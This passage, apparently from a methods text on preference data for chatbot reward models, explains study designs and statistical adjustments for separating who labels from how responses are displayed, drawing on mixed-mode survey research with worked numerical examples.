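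The same tests can compare presentations instead of groups. Hox and colleagues studied a Dutch panel survey that had switched from face-to-face interviews to a mix of web, telephone and face-to-face. Most of its scales were only partly equivalent across the three modes. Equivalence tended to improve when the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and people's scores from earlier rounds, though not for every scale. So some of the apparent difference in measurement probably arose because different people answered in each mode.

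In the job-loss example, the developer could ask more narrowly which response is more informative and which is more comforting. If labellers who disagreed about "helpful" agree on both questions, they see the responses in much the same way but differ over what "helpful" means. This doesn't prove that they misunderstood the question. People who value comfort may be more likely to take "helpful" to mean "comforting", in which case their reading of the word is a sign of what they prefer.

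Most preference datasets don't contain enough information to run these tests. Comparing groups that are only partly equivalent requires at least two questions that work the same way in each group. In a typical dataset, labellers answer only one question about each pair, namely which response is more helpful. If two groups interpret "helpful" differently, the difference can affect all their labels, and there is no other question to check them against. The developer would have to add more questions or interview labellers about what they took "helpful" to mean.

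## Study designs that separate the two effects

In the phone example, the missing number was the share of phone labellers who would prefer A if they saw the responses side by side. A developer who can still collect labels can estimate that number, or at least learn something about the two effects behind it, with five designs that each add something to ordinary labelling.

| What the developer adds | What can be estimated | What has to hold |
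|---|---|---|
| Random layouts for people who have already accepted the task | The presentation effect among labellers | Nobody leaves because of the layout |
| A second sample that sees only the benchmark presentation | S and M | Both samples represent the same people |
| A second round of labelling in a common presentation | Selection and presentation effects, relative to the people who answer the second round | The first round doesn't change the second, and second-round answers account for who took part in the first |
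| Repeated comparisons with the positions swapped | The rate of random error, and the average pull of position | Errors in the two answers are independent |
| Random payments for taking part | How the labels change as more reluctant people join | Payment changes who answers, but not what they answer |

### Random layouts after people accept

The developer sends an invitation that doesn't mention the layout, waits until each person accepts, and then picks that person's layout at random. With 500 people in each layout, the earlier results of 68% and 58% would give a presentation effect of −10 points, give or take about 6.

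The comparison has to include everyone who received a layout, even those who stop early. Suppose 50 of the 500 people with the stacked layout quit because they dislike scrolling, and 58% of the remaining 450 choose A. Depending on how the 50 would have answered, between 52% and 62% of the full group would have chosen A, so the effect could be between −16 and −6 points before allowing for chance.

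Randomizing the layout for every comparison requires fewer labellers, because each person works in both layouts and differences between people largely cancel out. But habits may carry over between layouts. For example, someone who learns to read only the top response in the stacked layout may then read only the left one when the responses are side by side. The developer can check for this by analysing only each person's first comparison, before any habit has formed.

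This design is harder to use with phones because their screens are too narrow for the side-by-side layout. A developer can randomise layouts on computers, but that measures the effect only for computer users, and a stacked layout on a large screen isn't quite what phone users see. Another option is to ask people which device they would choose and then assign devices at random. The developer can then measure the missing share among people who wanted a phone but got a computer, and so learn S as well as M. This works only if people accept a device they didn't choose.

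### A sample that sees only the benchmark

The developer can also keep the ordinary labelling process, in which a random sample of people choose their own device, and draw a second random sample from the same list of potential labellers. People in the second sample can label only on a computer, with the responses side by side.

The average benchmark answer of all labellers is a weighted average of the two groups' benchmark answers:

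E[Y_b] = P(G=b) × E[Y_b | G=b] + P(G=d) × E[Y_b | G=d]

The second sample gives the left-hand side, and the first gives everything on the right except the last term. Rearranging gives the missing share:

E[Y_b | G=d] = (E[Y_b] − P(G=b) × E[Y_b | G=b]) / P(G=d)

Suppose 60% of the first sample choose a computer and 62% of them prefer A, and the other 40% choose a phone and 50% of them prefer A. In the second sample, 58% prefer A. The missing share is (0.58 − 0.6 × 0.62) / 0.4 = 0.52. S is therefore 62 − 52 = 10 points and M is 50 − 52 = −2 points, so most of the 12-point gap comes from differences between the people who chose each device.

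This result is sensitive to small errors in the comparison sample. If that sample had given 56% instead of 58%, the missing share would be 47%, S would be 15 points and M would be +3. The formula divides the error by P(G=d), so an error of 2 points in the sample becomes an error of 5 points in both effects, which here reverses the sign of the presentation effect. The error grows more when fewer people choose the other presentation.

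Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues developed this method for the Dutch experiment that let people choose their survey mode. Their comparison sample came from the main European Social Survey, which used only face-to-face interviews. They included only people whose phone number they could match to the sampling list. In the main survey, 1,294 of the 2,674 such people approached gave complete responses. In the experiment, 352 of 878 did, 104 of them face to face, 88 by telephone and 160 on the web.

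The table gives the results for all three questions they analysed, with standard errors in brackets.

| Question | Chose face to face | Chose telephone or web | Main survey | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics (1 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.60 | 2.74 | 0.14 (0.10) | −0.11 (0.06) |
| Politics seems too complicated (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 3.04 | 2.95 | 0.38 (0.12) | 0.19 (0.09) |
| Voted in the last election | 82.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | −3.7 points (5.8) | −0.6 points (3.0) |

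In the second row, the average for everyone is 2.95, which is lower than the average for either group. If the mode made no difference, the overall average would lie between the two. Either the mode changed people's answers or the two samples represent different populations, though chance could also contribute.

The method assumes that the second explanation is false, which Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues call the representativity assumption. The evidence for it is mixed. Both samples came from the same list, and they didn't differ significantly in age, sex, household size, education or how urban their area was. But the response rate was 51.5% in the main survey and 44.7% in the experiment. The researchers suspect the experiment's rate was lower because it didn't send interviewers to people who chose the web questionnaire and then failed to complete it. The similar demographics support the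 assumption only if demographics are closely related to people's views on politics.

About three-quarters of the respondents in the experiment chose the telephone or the web, so the formula magnifies errors in the main survey's averages by only a third. Even so, if the main survey's average for the second question were 0.1 too low, M would fall from 0.19 to 0.06. The experiment was also small, with 352 respondents. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues calculate that about 650 would have been enough to detect small effects on the first two questions. For voting, no number of respondents in the experiment would have been enough to detect a 5-point selection effect reliably, because the main survey alone contributed too much chance error.

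*Evaluating Relative Mode Effects on Data Quality in Mixed-Mode Surveys* (Vannieuwenhuyze and Revilla, 2013) describes the same design as an instrumental-variable method. An instrumental variable affects which mode people use but has no other connection with their answers. In this design, the instrument is the survey for which a person was sampled. This description makes explicit a second assumption, that a face-to-face interview measures the same thing in both surveys. That assumption was also doubtful for the Dutch data, because interviewers in the main survey handed people a paper questionnaire for a supplementary set of questions, whereas those in the experiment asked the questions aloud. A labelling project should therefore give both samples the same instructions, pay and number of comparisons.

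Refusals are likely to be the main difficulty in labelling, because a computer-only offer may put off the people whose benchmark answers are missing. In the example above, suppose half of the people who would choose a phone decline the offer. They then make up a quarter of the second sample instead of 40%, and the share preferring A rises from 58% to 59.5%. The formula gives S = 6 and M = −6 instead of the correct values, 10 and −2. A lower acceptance rate in the second sample would alert the developer to the problem.

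### A second round in a common presentation

A developer can also have the same labellers judge the same comparisons twice. They first work in whatever presentation they have. Some weeks later, the developer shows them the comparisons again in the benchmark presentation, and also invites the people who declined the first time. Differences between the groups' answers in the second round can't come from the presentation, because everyone sees the same one.

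Buelens and colleagues did this with the 8,800 people in their four-mode experiment, which used the Dutch crime survey. In the first round, 61% responded face to face, 49% on paper, 45% by telephone and 29% on the web. Four to eight weeks later, interviewers approached almost everyone again, including those who had not responded. They approached about 80% face to face and the rest by telephone. This time, between 47% and 50% of each first-round mode group responded.

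The researchers used the second round to reweight the first instead of subtracting one answer from the other, because people's experiences can change in a few weeks. Suppose 10% of everyone in the second round report a crime, but only 8% of those who had also answered on the web do so. The analyst gives the web respondents who report a crime more weight until their share reaches 10%, then recalculates the first-round web average. The change in that average is due to selection, and any remaining difference from the face-to-face average is due to measurement.

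The table shows the difference between the web and face-to-face results, and how Buelens and colleagues divided it into components. Coverage refers to people without internet access.

| Answer | Web | Face to face | Nonresponse | Coverage | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences per 100 people in a year | 56.2 | 41.6 | −3.7 | +2.6 | +15.7 |
| Feels unsafe at times | 28.5% | 22.4% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +6.3 |
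| Employed | 65.1% | 56.1% | +5.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

Measurement accounts for nearly all of the difference on the two questions about crime and safety, while selection accounts for most of it on employment. In a labelling project, layout might likewise matter most for one kind of prompt and recruitment for another, so a split calculated for medical questions may not apply to poems.

Buelens and colleagues relied on four assumptions:

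- The second round attracts the same kinds of people as an ordinary face-to-face survey.
- The first round doesn't affect the answers in the second.
- Among people with the same second-round answers and official records, whether someone responded in the first round is unrelated to what they would have said.
- Using the telephone for some second-round interviews makes little difference.

The similar response rates support the first assumption. For the second, the researchers found no significant differences in second-round answers between people who had started in different modes. They could not test the third. Their models explained between 17% and 47% of the variation in the crime and safety answers, so they may have missed some differences. If the third assumption fails, part of the selection effect can be counted as measurement effect. The split also depends somewhat on the method. Reweighting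 the face-to-face respondents as well lowered the measurement effect on feeling unsafe from 6.3 to 3.7 points, although the researchers report no statistically significant differences between methods.

They also tried leaving out the second round, reweighting the first using only official records, such as age, income and household size, and attributing the remaining differences to measurement. The results were similar. This is encouraging for researchers who can't afford to contact people twice, but Buelens and colleagues warn that this method works only when selection effects are small or the records explain them. A labelling platform would need equally informative records on its members.

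A cheaper version re-interviews only some of the original respondents. *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data* (Klausch, Schouten and colleagues, 2017) used simulations to compare six ways of using such data to correct a survey. Their performance depended strongly on how the measurement error arose, but a method called inverse regression did particularly well in every scenario.

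Inverse regression usually means modelling the imperfect answer as a function of the benchmark answer, then working backwards. For choices, suppose some labellers who used the stacked layout return and see the responses side by side. Of those who now choose A, 75% had chosen A before. Of those who now choose B, 15% had chosen A before. If 48% of all the original labels favoured A, the share p who would choose A side by side satisfies

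0.48 = 0.75p + 0.15(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.55. The people who return may like A more or less than the others do, and the calculation still works if the 75% and 15% rates apply to everyone. Predicting benchmark answers directly from stacked ones would be less reliable, because those predictions also depend on how popular A is among the people who return.

Some labellers will choose differently the second time even if nothing on the screen has changed. The developer should therefore show a random half of the returning labellers the original layout again. If 20% of that half change their answer, and 30% of those who switch layouts do, only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence that layout affects individual choices.

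Whether a second round is worth its cost depends on the size of the presentation effect. Schouten, Klausch and colleagues concluded in *A Cost–Benefit Analysis of Reinterview Designs* (2024) that a second round might be useful for the Dutch Health Survey but not for the Labour Force Survey, where measurement differences between survey modes were fairly small.

### Repeats with the positions swapped

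Researchers who study voters or consumers often use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates, whose features are randomly selected. The task is similar to choosing between two chatbot responses. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, collected new data for eight published conjoint studies. Their 3,289 respondents answered five questions and then the first one again, with the left and right profiles switched. People chose the same profile both times in 77% of cases on average, and in 73% to 81% of cases in the individual studies. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

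Clayton and colleagues assume that each person really prefers one option but reports the wrong one with probability τ. If errors in the two answers are independent, the answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate R is therefore

R = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

and solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 77% implies an error rate of about 13%. The analyst can then correct the share choosing A:

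true share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

With τ = 0.13, the correction raises an observed share of 62% to 66% and the implied reward gap from 0.49 to 0.68. For a single group, the correction always moves the share away from 50%, because random errors pull it towards 50%.

The correction can also change the apparent difference in taste between groups. Suppose 62% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 choose A, with error rates of 10% and 20%. The corrected shares are 65% and 67%, so group 2 likes A slightly more. When Clayton and colleagues recalculated thousands of differences between groups in the eight studies, the correction increased about 82% of them, decreased 12% and reversed the sign of 5%. Younger, non-white and male respondents often gave less consistent answers, so a developer comparing groups of labellers should estimate a separate error rate for each group.

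Swapping positions in the repeat matters because some labellers always pick the same side. In the earlier example, 60% of careful labellers prefer A, and a fifth of all labellers choose whatever is on the left. With each order equally common, A gets 58% of the labels. If the repeat keeps the same order, everyone gives the same answer again, and the estimated error rate is zero. If it swaps the positions, the labellers who always choose the left contradict themselves, and agreement falls to 80%. The formula then gives an error rate of 11% and a corrected share of about 60%, which is almost exactly right even though these errors aren't independent.

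The formula combines position effects with every other kind of random error, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst can separate them by repeating each comparison with the sides switched and counting which side people chose when they changed their answer. Suppose 100 labellers see a comparison twice, and 68 choose the same response both times, 24 choose the left side both times and 8 choose the right. If position had no effect, the last two numbers would be about equal. The difference of 16 implies that moving a response from right to left raises its share by 16 points on average. In three further surveys, Clayton and colleagues also compared repeats with and without the switch. Agreement was slightly lower without it in two of them, which suggests that position mattered little in their experiments, though this may not hold for long chatbot responses.

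The correction misses mistakes that people make consistently. A labeller who always takes length as a sign of quality will choose the longer response both times, so τ will be zero. The correction also requires that error rates be unrelated to which option people prefer. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that agreement depended on the content of the profiles. In one test, they measured agreement for 48 combinations of headlines and news sources in two separate samples, and the results were only weakly correlated (0.23), about what chance would produce. Labellers might still judge two responses more consistently when they differ greatly in quality than when they are nearly equal.

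*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested 75 comparisons of actual chatbot responses and found 68% agreement. If errors were symmetric and independent, the error rate would be (1 − √0.36) / 2 = 20%. It would be 15% when people had originally called one response "much better" and 29% when they had called it "slightly better".

These figures are only a rough illustration. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% range for the error rate would run from about 12% to 31%, and comparisons by the same person probably aren't independent. The formula also doesn't allow for the answer "about the same", which people could give. If half of the 24 mismatches were changes to that answer, the remaining comparisons would show 81% agreement and an error rate of 11%. The paper doesn't report swapping the positions, so a habit of choosing one side may have counted as consistency. On the random-utility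 view, some of the apparent error may also come from mild preferences.

### Random payments for people who decline

All of these designs leave out people who never answer. A developer can learn something about them by inviting a random sample, offering each person a low or a high payment at random, and showing everyone who accepts the same benchmark presentation. If the average labels differ between the two payment groups, the people who join only for the higher payment have different preferences from those who would have joined anyway.

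Suppose 30% of people accept the low payment and 66% of them prefer A. With the high payment, 50% accept and 62% prefer A. If everyone who would accept the low payment would also accept the high one, the extra 20% of people must have a share of

(0.50 × 0.62 − 0.30 × 0.66) / 0.20 = 0.56

Preference for A therefore falls from 66% among the most willing people to 56% among the more reluctant. The other half of the population hasn't answered, so without further assumptions the overall share preferring A could be from 31% to 81%. If the remaining people prefer A no more often than the reluctant group, the overall share is at most 59%. If preference for A keeps falling at the same rate among even less willing people, the overall share is about 52%.

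In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in a survey of working conditions and employment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The survey offered randomly assigned payments, and the researchers linked it to official records on both participants and nonparticipants. They found large differences in labour market outcomes between the two groups.

The records also let Dutz and colleagues check different corrections against the truth. A single scale of reluctance can be too simple. One person may decline because the pay is too low, while another never opens the invitation, and only the first will respond to a higher offer. Their model allows people to differ in two unobserved ways when they decide whether to take part. Its ranges were narrower and closer to the truth than those from the other methods they tried. No official register records which chatbot response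 a person would prefer, so a labelling project couldn't check its own extrapolation this way.

Money might also affect the answers themselves, for instance if better-paid labellers read more carefully. A developer can test this by offering everyone the low payment, then unexpectedly raising it to the high payment for a random half of those who accept. Both halves accepted the same offer, so any difference between their labels comes from the money.

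A project with no money for random payments could use the order in which people reply. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) measures how late respondents differ from early ones and extrapolates to people who never respond. The developer only needs to record when each person answered and how many reminders they had received. But the method assumes that the trend from early to late respondents extends to people who never respond, so it would fail if late respondents were merely busy while the people who never answered objected to AI.

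### A small crossed design for preference data

A developer can combine several of these methods in one study by varying recruitment and presentation independently. Suppose the question is whether a dataset overstates people's liking for long responses. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 people at random from a list that covers the target population.
2. Make half of them the usual offer. Give the other half higher pay and more reminders.
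3. After people accept, randomly assign each of them the side-by-side or the stacked layout.
4. Show everyone the same 40 comparisons between a long and a short response, with the order randomised.
5. Repeat five of the comparisons at the end with the positions swapped.

Suppose 300 people accept the usual offer and 600 accept the better one. The table gives invented figures for the share of labels that favour the longer response.

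| Recruitment | Side by side (benchmark) | Stacked | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual offer | 66% | 56% | −10 points |
| Higher pay and reminders | 61% | 55% | −6 points |
| Difference due to recruitment | 5 points | 1 point | |

Comparing columns gives the presentation effect within each pool, and comparing rows shows how the pools differ within each layout. A developer who compared the pools only in the stacked layout would see a 1-point difference and might conclude that the choice of labellers hardly matters.

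The better offer doubled the number of people who joined, so the developer can also calculate results for the additional people. Their share must be 56% side by side and 54% stacked to produce the overall figures of 61% and 55%. The layout therefore changes their answers by only 2 points, compared with 10 points for the people who accept the usual offer. This calculation assumes that the higher pay doesn't change anyone's answers, so it would be useful to test that by giving some of the usual group a surprise raise.

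The repeated comparisons help explain the presentation effect. If people contradict themselves more often in the stacked layout, it may simply be causing more random errors, which pull the share towards 50%. If they are equally consistent in both layouts, the stacked one is more likely to be changing what they attend to.

A study of this size can't estimate the effects precisely for any single comparison. The 4-point difference between the two presentation effects would have a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over all 40 comparisons would reduce the standard error to about 2 points, if different answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The study would need about 40,000 labels, including the repeats.

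Even with the better offer, 400 of the 1,000 people would not take part. Without assumptions about their preferences, the share of the whole population that favours the longer response in the benchmark layout could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. A third, still higher payment would narrow that range if it persuaded more people to join. It would also show whether preferences keep shifting in the same direction.

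## Statistical separation in data already collected

A developer who can't run a new study can estimate the missing share (the proportion of phone labellers who would prefer A if they saw the options side by side) only by assuming something about either the labellers or the layout. Which assumptions are defensible depends on what else the dataset records.

### Adjusting for who got which layout

Suppose the dataset includes each labeller's age. On phones, 70% of labellers are under 35, compared with 30% on computers. Among computer labellers, 48% of the under-35s and 68% of the others prefer A, which gives the overall figure of 62%. If people of the same age have the same tastes whichever device they use, the developer can estimate the missing share by giving the computer labellers the age mix of the phone labellers:

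0.7 × 48% + 0.3 × 68% = 54%

S is then 62 − 54 = 8 points and M is 50 − 54 = −4 points, so two-thirds of the 12-point gap comes from selection.

This method is back-door adjustment, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If X stands for the covariates (the recorded traits used in the adjustment), the general formula is

E[Y_b | G=d] = Σ_x E[Y_b | G=b, X=x] × P(X=x | G=d)

Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues set out two assumptions behind adjusting for covariates X. The first is that X captures all of the selection, so that people with the same X would, on average, give the same answers in the benchmark layout, whichever layout they actually got. If X is only age, this fails when people who label on phones do so while commuting and prefer short answers whatever their age. The second is that the presentation does not alter X. A layout cannot change a labeller's age, but a stacked layout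 may make people read faster. An analyst who matches labellers on reading time will then count part of the layout's effect as selection.

The labels can't confirm either assumption, because both concern answers that nobody gave. The method also needs, for every type of labeller who used a phone, some labellers of the same type who used a computer.

### Adjusting for how the layout changes answers

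Front-door adjustment uses covariates that explain the presentation effect instead of the selection. Suppose the labelling tool records whether each person viewed both responses in full. On computers 80% did, but on phones, where A is at the bottom, only 50% did. Among phone labellers, 70% of those who viewed both responses preferred A, compared with 30% of the rest. If the phone labellers would have viewed both as often as the computer labellers did, the missing share is

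0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Now S is 0 and M is −12, so the layout accounts for the whole gap. The same labels gave S = 8 and M = −4 when age was the covariate.

With F as the covariate that carries the effect, the formula is

E[Y_b | G=d] = Σ_f E[Y_d | G=d, F=f] × P(F=f | G=b)

This method also requires two assumptions that nobody can test with the labels alone. The first is that the layout affects answers only through F, which is false if small text makes people misjudge even the responses they read in full. The second is that people who skim only on a phone have the same tastes as people who skim everywhere, because the formula treats the two groups as interchangeable.

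The other assumption is that selection does not affect F, so both groups of labellers would have the same average F in the same layout. But people who choose phones may be in more of a hurry. If only 60% of them would view both responses on a computer, the missing share is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%, the same figure the age adjustment gave.

Reading time and perceived effort are natural candidates for F in a labelling project. For surveys, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues suggest measuring how burdensome people found the task, how many questions they skipped and how often they picked the first or last option.

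### Two answers from one survey

The Belgian survey about surveys, in which the two methods disagreed about how much people liked taking part, also asked for five other opinions. In all, 473 people completed it by post, 26 of them only after an interviewer had contacted them, and 124 completed it face to face. For the back-door model, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues combined age, gender, education, employment, household size and having an email address into a single estimate of how likely each person was to reply by post. The front-door model used only the question about how pleasant the survey had been.

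The table gives the effects on a five-point scale, where a higher score always means a better opinion of surveys. The face-to-face interview is the benchmark. A negative S means people who replied by post think better of surveys than the others, and a negative M means they would have sounded more positive to an interviewer.

| Opinion about surveys | Back-door S | Back-door M | Front-door S | Front-door M |
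|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| A waste of time | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Keep people from more important things | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Boring | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Likes taking part | −0.16 | 0.18 | −0.57 | −0.23 |
| An invasion of privacy | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

None of the back-door effects in the table is clearly different from zero, but all six front-door values of M are, as are the front-door values of S for boredom and for liking surveys.

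A back-door adjustment can detect selection only through covariates that are related to the answers. In this survey, education helped predict who replied by post, but almost none of the covariates predicted people's opinions. Reweighting people by traits unrelated to their opinions does not change the average opinion, so the small values of S were almost inevitable. The later people returned the postal questionnaire, the lower they scored on all six opinions, which is separate evidence of selection.

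The front-door covariate was related to both the survey mode and the opinions, but the estimates that rely on it could be biased in either direction. People who ignored the postal questionnaire probably enjoy surveys less in any mode, which would make the front-door effects too small. But someone who already thinks surveys are a waste of time may find this one unpleasant because of that opinion, rather than form the opinion because the survey was unpleasant. The model would then overstate the effect of the interviewer.

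Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of covariates rather than the formulas. They suggest combining the two kinds, for instance by using age and education to remove selection from the answers about pleasure. They also suggest asking people which survey mode they prefer, because that preference should predict who answers in which mode more accurately than demographics do.

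### Stated preference as a covariate

*Assessing the Use of Mode Preference as a Covariate for the Estimation* (Vandenplas, Loosveldt and Vannieuwenhuyze, 2016) tested that last idea in Estonia. The survey invited 925 people to complete a web questionnaire, then sent interviewers to those who hadn't, and obtained 356 responses on the web and 230 face to face. Respondents rated how often they would respond to similar surveys by web, by telephone and face to face, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating for the web was 2.50 among web respondents and 1.60 among face-to-face respondents.

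Adding these ratings to demographic traits made it much easier to predict who had answered on the web. The AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, fell from 724.5 to 420.6. But the predicted probabilities of answering on the web then correlated less strongly with the answers to nine of the ten questions about surveys and immigration. For attitudes to immigrants from poorer countries, the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.15.

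The estimated effects also became erratic. S moved from 0.07 to −0.42 on a four-point question about how many people of the majority's ethnic group Estonia should admit, although the researchers had expected web respondents to be more favourable to immigration.

People tend to endorse whichever survey mode they are using, so the stated preference may largely have reflected the mode. With the improved prediction, the fifth of the sample most likely to answer on the web also included no face-to-face respondents for comparison, so those 112 people had to be given a weight of zero. Vandenplas and colleagues then combined the three ratings into one underlying preference, using a method meant to remove the influence of the mode. The estimates returned to roughly what demographics alone had given, but the improvement in prediction disappeared.

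The test covered only 556 people, and nobody knew the true selection effects, so stated preference might still work elsewhere. A labelling project could at least avoid the main problem by asking about preferred devices on a sign-up form that everyone completes by the same method before seeing any comparisons.

### Weighting labellers to match the population

Both adjustments compare one group of labellers with another. To correct for people who are underrepresented in the whole pool, an analyst can use the same arithmetic as in back-door adjustment, but with the population's mix of traits. This is post-stratification. It gives every label from a group the weight

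w = population share / sample share

Take the earlier pool in which one half of the population was a third as likely to answer as the other.

| Group | Population share | Sample share | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less willing half | 50% | 25% | 2 | 50% |
| More willing half | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 70% |

Weighting lowers A's share of the labels from 65% to the correct 60%. It also loses some precision, because a quarter of the labels now carry half the total weight. The analyst can measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 labels it is 750, so they are about as informative as 750 equally weighted ones.

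Weights don't correct for differences within a group between people who label and people who don't. Suppose that in the less willing half, the four-fifths who never label prefer A 40% of the time. The true share is then 42% in that half and 56% in the whole population, but the weighted figure is still 60%. To correct this, an analyst would need a trait that distinguishes the people who label from those who don't, along with its share of the population. Census tables give that share for age and gender, but not for impatience or a liking for detail.

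Weighting also does not remove presentation effects. If everyone labelled in a layout that lowers A's share by 10 points, the weighted figure would be 50% instead of 60%. Weighting can increase the total error if it gives more influence to the people the layout affects most.

### Modelling answers that are missing because of what they would be

Post-stratification also fails when people skip a comparison because of the answer they would have given. A selection model deals with this by combining an equation for what people prefer with one for their chance of answering, which may depend on that preference.

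Suppose 100 experienced cooks and 100 beginners see a comparison between two recipes, and the dataset records who skipped it.

| | Chose A | Chose B | Skipped | A's share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| Beginners | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

Let q_A be the chance that someone who prefers A answers, and q_B the chance that someone who prefers B does. Assume that these chances are the same for cooks and beginners. The number of cooks who prefer A is then 60/q_A and the number who prefer B is 10/q_B. Each group has 100 people, so

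60/q_A + 10/q_B = 100

40/q_A + 20/q_B = 100

The solution is q_A = 0.8 and q_B = 0.4, so 75 of the cooks and 50 of the beginners prefer A. That is 62.5% overall, whereas 77% of the recorded answers favor A.

The result depends on an excluded variable, meaning one that appears in one equation but not the other. Here that variable is cooking experience, which the model assumes affects what people prefer but has no separate effect on whether they answer. If beginners instead skip more often because they lack confidence, and which recipe people prefer does not affect whether they skip, then 86% and 67% are the correct shares. Both explanations reproduce every number in the table exactly, so a test of fit cannot distinguish between them.

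An assumed distribution can take the place of the excluded variable. If very few of the recorded ratings are low, that could mean that dissatisfied people didn't answer, or that everyone answered and opinions were lopsided. The recorded ratings would look the same in both cases. An analyst who assumes that ratings follow a bell curve would naturally infer that dissatisfied people didn't answer.

Pfeffermann and Preminger (2021), in *Estimation Under Mode Effects and Proxy Surveys, Accounting for Non-ignorable Nonresponse*, extend this approach to cover presentation as well. They use three equations:

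- The first gives the probability of each true answer.
- The second gives the probability that a person responds in each survey mode or not at all, which may depend on the true answer.
- The third gives the probability that the recorded answer matches the true one, which may depend on the mode.

The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which mode gives the right answers. In a simulation, the true share of positive answers was 67%, but the recorded share was only 52%. If everyone had responded, errors in the answers would still have lowered the share to 62%. The model's estimates averaged 67% over 1,000 samples. This is a favourable test, though, because the simulated data came from the same equations that the researchers fitted.

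The method requires a continuous variable that appears in only one of the first two equations. Pfeffermann and Preminger used age as that variable when they applied the method to an Israeli crime survey to estimate how many people had a degree. Their equations let age affect whether someone has a degree, but not whether a person with a given degree status, gender and country of birth responds online, by telephone or not at all. This assumption is hard to accept because younger people are more likely to choose the web.

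Existing datasets sometimes contain accidental repeats, which require less modelling. In Israel's 2018 agricultural census, 210 farmers answered both by telephone and online after receiving a reminder by mistake. They reported an average of 5.8 workers by telephone and 5.9 online, but 79 of them gave different numbers in the two modes. Nobody answered twice in the same mode, so it is impossible to tell how much of the inconsistency was due to the mode. A developer can look for labellers who happened to judge the same pair on two devices.

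### Position and labeller terms in a reward model

An analyst can also build a presentation effect into the Bradley-Terry formula. For screen position, the simplest version is

P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B + c × p)

where p is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. If the project randomised the order, c measures the average pull of the left side. If a new model's responses always appeared on the left, c is inseparable from the quality of the new model.

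Even with random order, the position term may describe the effect badly, because it treats position as a small bonus in everyone's judgement. In the earlier example, a fifth of labels came from people who always chose the left response without judging at all, and A won 68% of the time on the left and 48% on the right. The formula fits these figures with c = 0.42 and a reward gap of 0.34. The correct gap is 0.41, and a model without the position term would give 0.32, so the term makes little difference.

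A model does better if it allows for some labels going to the left automatically. If 20% of labels do, A's 48% on the right must come from the other 80%, and 0.48 / 0.8 gives the correct share of 60%. It takes many pairs to distinguish this model from one that gives the left response a small bonus, because both fit a single pair's two win rates perfectly. People who always choose the left create the same 20-point difference even when one response is far better, whereas the effect of a small bonus shrinks as the responses become less evenly matched.

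Labeller terms need similar care. A labeller's general generosity cancels out when the same person judges both responses, so a labeller term has to multiply something that differs between them:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B + c_i × p + g_i × (length_A − length_B))

Here c_i is labeller i's bias towards the response on the left, and g_i is their preference for longer responses. If labellers work in both layouts, the analyst can add a term for how much the stacked layout changes the appeal of length. If each labeller uses only one device, the analyst cannot separate that change from the average g_i of the phone labellers.

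These terms also require many labels per person. With 20 labels, the standard error of c_i is at least 0.45, which is larger than the position effect in the example. Analysts therefore usually assume that the values of c_i are normally distributed and pull the noisy estimates towards the average. The estimates of g_i describe only the people who labelled, so analysts still have to weight them to represent the population.

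### Labelling probabilities that the developer knows

Most of these methods have to estimate or assume why some labels are missing. Neither is necessary when the developer chose which comparisons to label at random, with recorded probabilities. Suppose a project labels 10% of 1,000 easy comparisons and 50% of 1,000 hard ones. Labellers choose the longer response 80% of the time on the easy comparisons and 50% of the time on the hard ones, so they choose it in 330 of the 600 labelled comparisons, or 55%. Weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling probability, 1/0.1 = 10 for easy comparisons and 1/0.5 = 2 for hard ones, gives 65%, the correct figure for all 2,000 comparisons.

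*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to spend a limited labelling budget. For each item, the method sets the probability of buying an exact score, only a cheaper preference between two AI-generated scores, or nothing. These probabilities depend only on information available for every item, so the labels are missing at random by design. The method chooses them to make the final estimate as precise as the budget allows, while keeping the chance of an exact score above zero for every item.

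The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". The method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on exact scores, and the intervals still contained the reference value about as often as they should. The researchers also proved that cheap preferences can't completely replace exact scores if the scores contain information that the preferences lack.

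Dong and colleagues computed each preference in this test by checking which AI-generated score was closer to the human one. Because no person made the comparisons, neither the choice of labellers nor the layout could affect them. With real labellers, the developer knows only the probability of offering a comparison. The probability of getting a label is that probability multiplied by the labeller's chance of answering, which is unknown.

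### Response times

Many labelling tools record how long each choice took. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others, and long responses take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups. Each group contains one labeller's choices within one of eight categories of total response length.

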